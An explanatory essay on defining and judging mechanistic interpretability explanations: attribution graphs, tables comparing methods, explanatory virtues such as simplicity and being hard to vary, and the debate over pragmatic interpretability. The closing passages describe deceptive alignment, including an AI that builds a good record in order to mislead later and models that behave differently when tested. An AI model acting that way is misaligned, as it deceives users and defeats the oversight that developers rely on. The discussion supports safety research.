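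An attribution graph can still be a good source of hypotheses about the original model. If "Texas" is an intermediate step in the original, replacing it there with "California" should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", and Anthropic's researchers found that this kind of swap worked. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* adds a useful control by checking that changing an equal number of unrelated features in the same layers does not have the same effect. An attribution graph explains only the substitute model unless tests like these provide evidence that the original uses the same mechanism.

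### The methods compared

The table applies the four requirements to each method as researchers typically use it. A dagger marks Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own verdicts. The others are inferences from their definition.

| Method | Model-level | Ontic | Causal-mechanistic | Falsifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Yes | Yes, but names only parts of the input | No | Yes |
| Probes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
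| Clustering | Yes | Unclear | No † | Yes † |
| Sparse autoencoders | Yes | Disputed | Partly † | Yes † |
| Concept-based methods | Yes | Unclear | No † | Yes |
| Propositional interpretability | Yes, if about the network alone | Disputed | No † | If the attitudes predict something |
| Descriptions of activations in words | Yes | Unclear | No | If someone tests them |
| Steering | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes |
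| Activation patching and circuits | Yes | Yes, if the parts are the network's own | Yes, for circuits with a known algorithm † | Yes † |
| Attribution graphs | Yes, for the substitute | Disputed | Yes for the substitute, partly for the original | Yes |

Researchers often combine methods, and together they can meet a requirement that none of them meets alone. For example, a probe can find a direction, patching can show that the model uses it, and an analysis of the weights can show how the model computes it.

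### Valid explanations that explain very little

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation valid if it meets all four requirements, but such an explanation isn't necessarily good. Their example is the "straightforward explanation", the full list of a network's calculations on an input. It meets the requirements because it is about the network itself, every number in it occurs there, each step leads to the next, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But a model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 7 billion multiplications per token, so reading the list for a single token at one multiplication per second would take more than 220 years.

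An explanation can also be trivial because it contains too little. Gauderis and colleagues point out that describing a component as "a mathematical function" is correct but useless. They exclude this description by limiting the error allowed for each component, and they disfavor the full list of calculations by preferring shorter explanations.

It is debatable whether the full list is even a valid explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a causal-mechanistic explanation as one that identifies the relevant components, and a list of everything doesn't single them out. A stricter reading of this requirement would exclude the list, but we would then have to decide how much selection is enough. Judging validity separately from quality avoids this problem.

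### What makes an explanation good

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Virtues Framework collects qualities that philosophers have proposed as signs that an explanation is true. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important of these for choosing between valid explanations.

Different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. Parsimony counts the things an explanation names, and conciseness counts the bits needed to write it down. Suppose one autoencoder describes an activation with 50 features from a dictionary of a million, and another does equally well with 60 features from a dictionary of a thousand. The first description is more parsimonious. But picking one item out of a million takes about 20 bits and one out of a thousand about 10, so the first description needs about 1,000 bits and the second about 600 (ignoring feature strengths).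 Ayonrinde and two co-authors proposed in 2024 that researchers should judge autoencoders by conciseness, partly because judging by parsimony favors ever larger dictionaries that split features ever more finely. A third measure is the length of the shortest program that could produce the explanation.

Fruitfulness is success with observations that were not available when someone devised the explanation:

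accuracy = P(original observations | *E*)

fruitfulness = P(new observations | *E*)

*E* is the explanation. An account of how a model completes sentences about two people would be fruitful if it also predicted the model's mistakes on sentences about three people.

An explanation is hard to vary if its details all do some work, so that nobody can easily adjust it to fit awkward results. The story of Demeter is easy to vary, because another goddess with another grievance would explain winter equally well. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted towards the sun for half the year and away from it for the other half, is hard to vary. Without the tilt there would be no seasons, and the same tilt explains why they are reversed in the southern hemisphere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

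hv(*E*) = log(accuracy of *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *k* is a measure of complexity. A local maximum means that no small edit gives a higher value. Suppose an explanation has a log accuracy of −10 and a complexity of 40, for a total of −50. Adding an exception for some awkward cases raises the log accuracy to −7 but the complexity to 48, and the total falls to −55, so the exception isn't worth having. If deleting a clause lowers the log accuracy to −11 but the complexity to 34, the total rises to −45. The original was then not hard to vary, because it contained a clause that did too little work.

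The formula does not quite capture the idea. Replacing Demeter with another goddess changes neither the accuracy nor the complexity, so the story could still be at a local maximum. Requiring every small edit to make the explanation worse would rule out all explanations, because someone can always rename a variable without changing anything else. The definition needs to distinguish changes of content from changes of wording.

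Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods by how much each encourages these and other virtues. One method, compact proofs, uses an explanation of a network to derive a guarantee about its accuracy.

| Method | Causal-mechanistic | Falsifiable | Appeals to general laws | Main strength or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Poor | Good | Poor | Simple, but not very accurate for complex models |
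| Sparse autoencoders | Moderate | Good | Poor | Some features have little effect on the model's output |
| Circuits | Good | Good | Poor | Researchers usually study each circuit in isolation |
| Compact proofs | Good | Good | Moderate | Directly reward accuracy and simplicity, but do not yet work well for much larger models |

They also rate compact proofs as good at favouring explanations that are hard to vary, and clustering and sparse autoencoders as only moderate. A feature that hardly affects the output is easy to vary, because a researcher could change it without making the explanation's predictions about behaviour worse. Circuits score only moderately for simplicity and poorly for fruitfulness.

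These ratings are the judgement of two researchers, Ayonrinde and Jaburi, and Jaburi has worked on compact proofs. Still, the low scores for general laws and for unification (explaining many things with the same few ideas) point to a real weakness. The two researchers compare listing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in a forest without learning how the species evolved or affect one another. They see induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, as a more promising finding because models reuse them in many tasks.

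### Should the definition guide research?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition excludes concept-based research, propositional interpretability and reading a model's chain of thought, but they expect that all three could be useful in practice or provide material for mechanistic research.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, draw the boundary differently. They define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Their classification includes methods that only observe a network as well as methods that intervene on it, and they note that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic. Their definition describes what the field works on, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sets a standard for its results. A probe can therefore belong to the field under Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definition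 without giving a mechanistic explanation under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's.

A more important disagreement is over whether mechanistic explanation is the right goal. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. Under its new "pragmatic" approach, researchers start from a problem that matters for safety, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. For example, they might train a model to keep a secret and then compare how well different methods uncover it. They can read the model's chain of thought or use a simple probe if that works.

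Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders were one reason for the change. The team had found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a similar result by Subhash Kantamneni and other researchers, in which autoencoders did no better than a standard statistical method on 113 text classification tasks. Autoencoders may have offered a more ambitious kind of explanation, but they did not improve performance.

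Aghzal and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Orgad and others, who argue that interpretability research lacks standards for judging whether its findings are actionable, and that few of those findings have led to concrete improvements in performance. Aghzal and colleagues use "explain" to cover both understanding a model's internals and being able to improve the model. This makes usefulness part of the word's meaning, but it makes it harder to describe a case like theirs, in which they could correct most of an agent's errors without knowing what caused them.

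Ayonrinde and Jaburi already count usefulness as a type of fruitfulness. They treat success on a practical task as evidence for an explanation, because a true account of a network should help people do things with it. The evidence is weaker when a false account would have helped just as much. For example, a researcher might believe a steering direction represents honesty when it represents formal language, and still find that steering with it reduces false statements on a particular test.

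The case for faithful mechanistic explanations is strongest when tests reveal little about a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an AI that recommends buying a stock. Its record of good advice is one reason to trust it, but an AI with its own aims could build up such a record to mislead the user later. They argue that people should want to know why the AI made the recommendation, especially when the stakes are high. Tests also cannot cover every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of just 20 tokens.

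Barez and colleagues likewise warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Such a model could pass every behavioural test and fail only once it is in use. Someone who understood the mechanism behind its answers could in principle discover the deception before then.

This is a good argument for seeking faithful mechanisms, but it gives little support for relying on current explanations. To show that a model is not deceptive, a researcher would have to know that the explanation left out nothing important. An attribution graph with a replacement score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the influence on a single answer unexplained, and any deception could be in that fifth. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic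 interpretability for safety.

Which standard to use therefore depends largely on whether researchers can test a method under the conditions in which people will rely on it. A company that filters harmful requests can keep checking its probe against new requests and retrain it when it starts to fail, so it may never need to know how the model recognises harm. Someone who wants assurance about a rare situation, or about a model that may behave differently when it detects a test, cannot run such checks. The web agent shows how a useful method can fail without warning. Without an account of the mechanism, the researchers had no basis for predicting that a new list format would weaken their correction.
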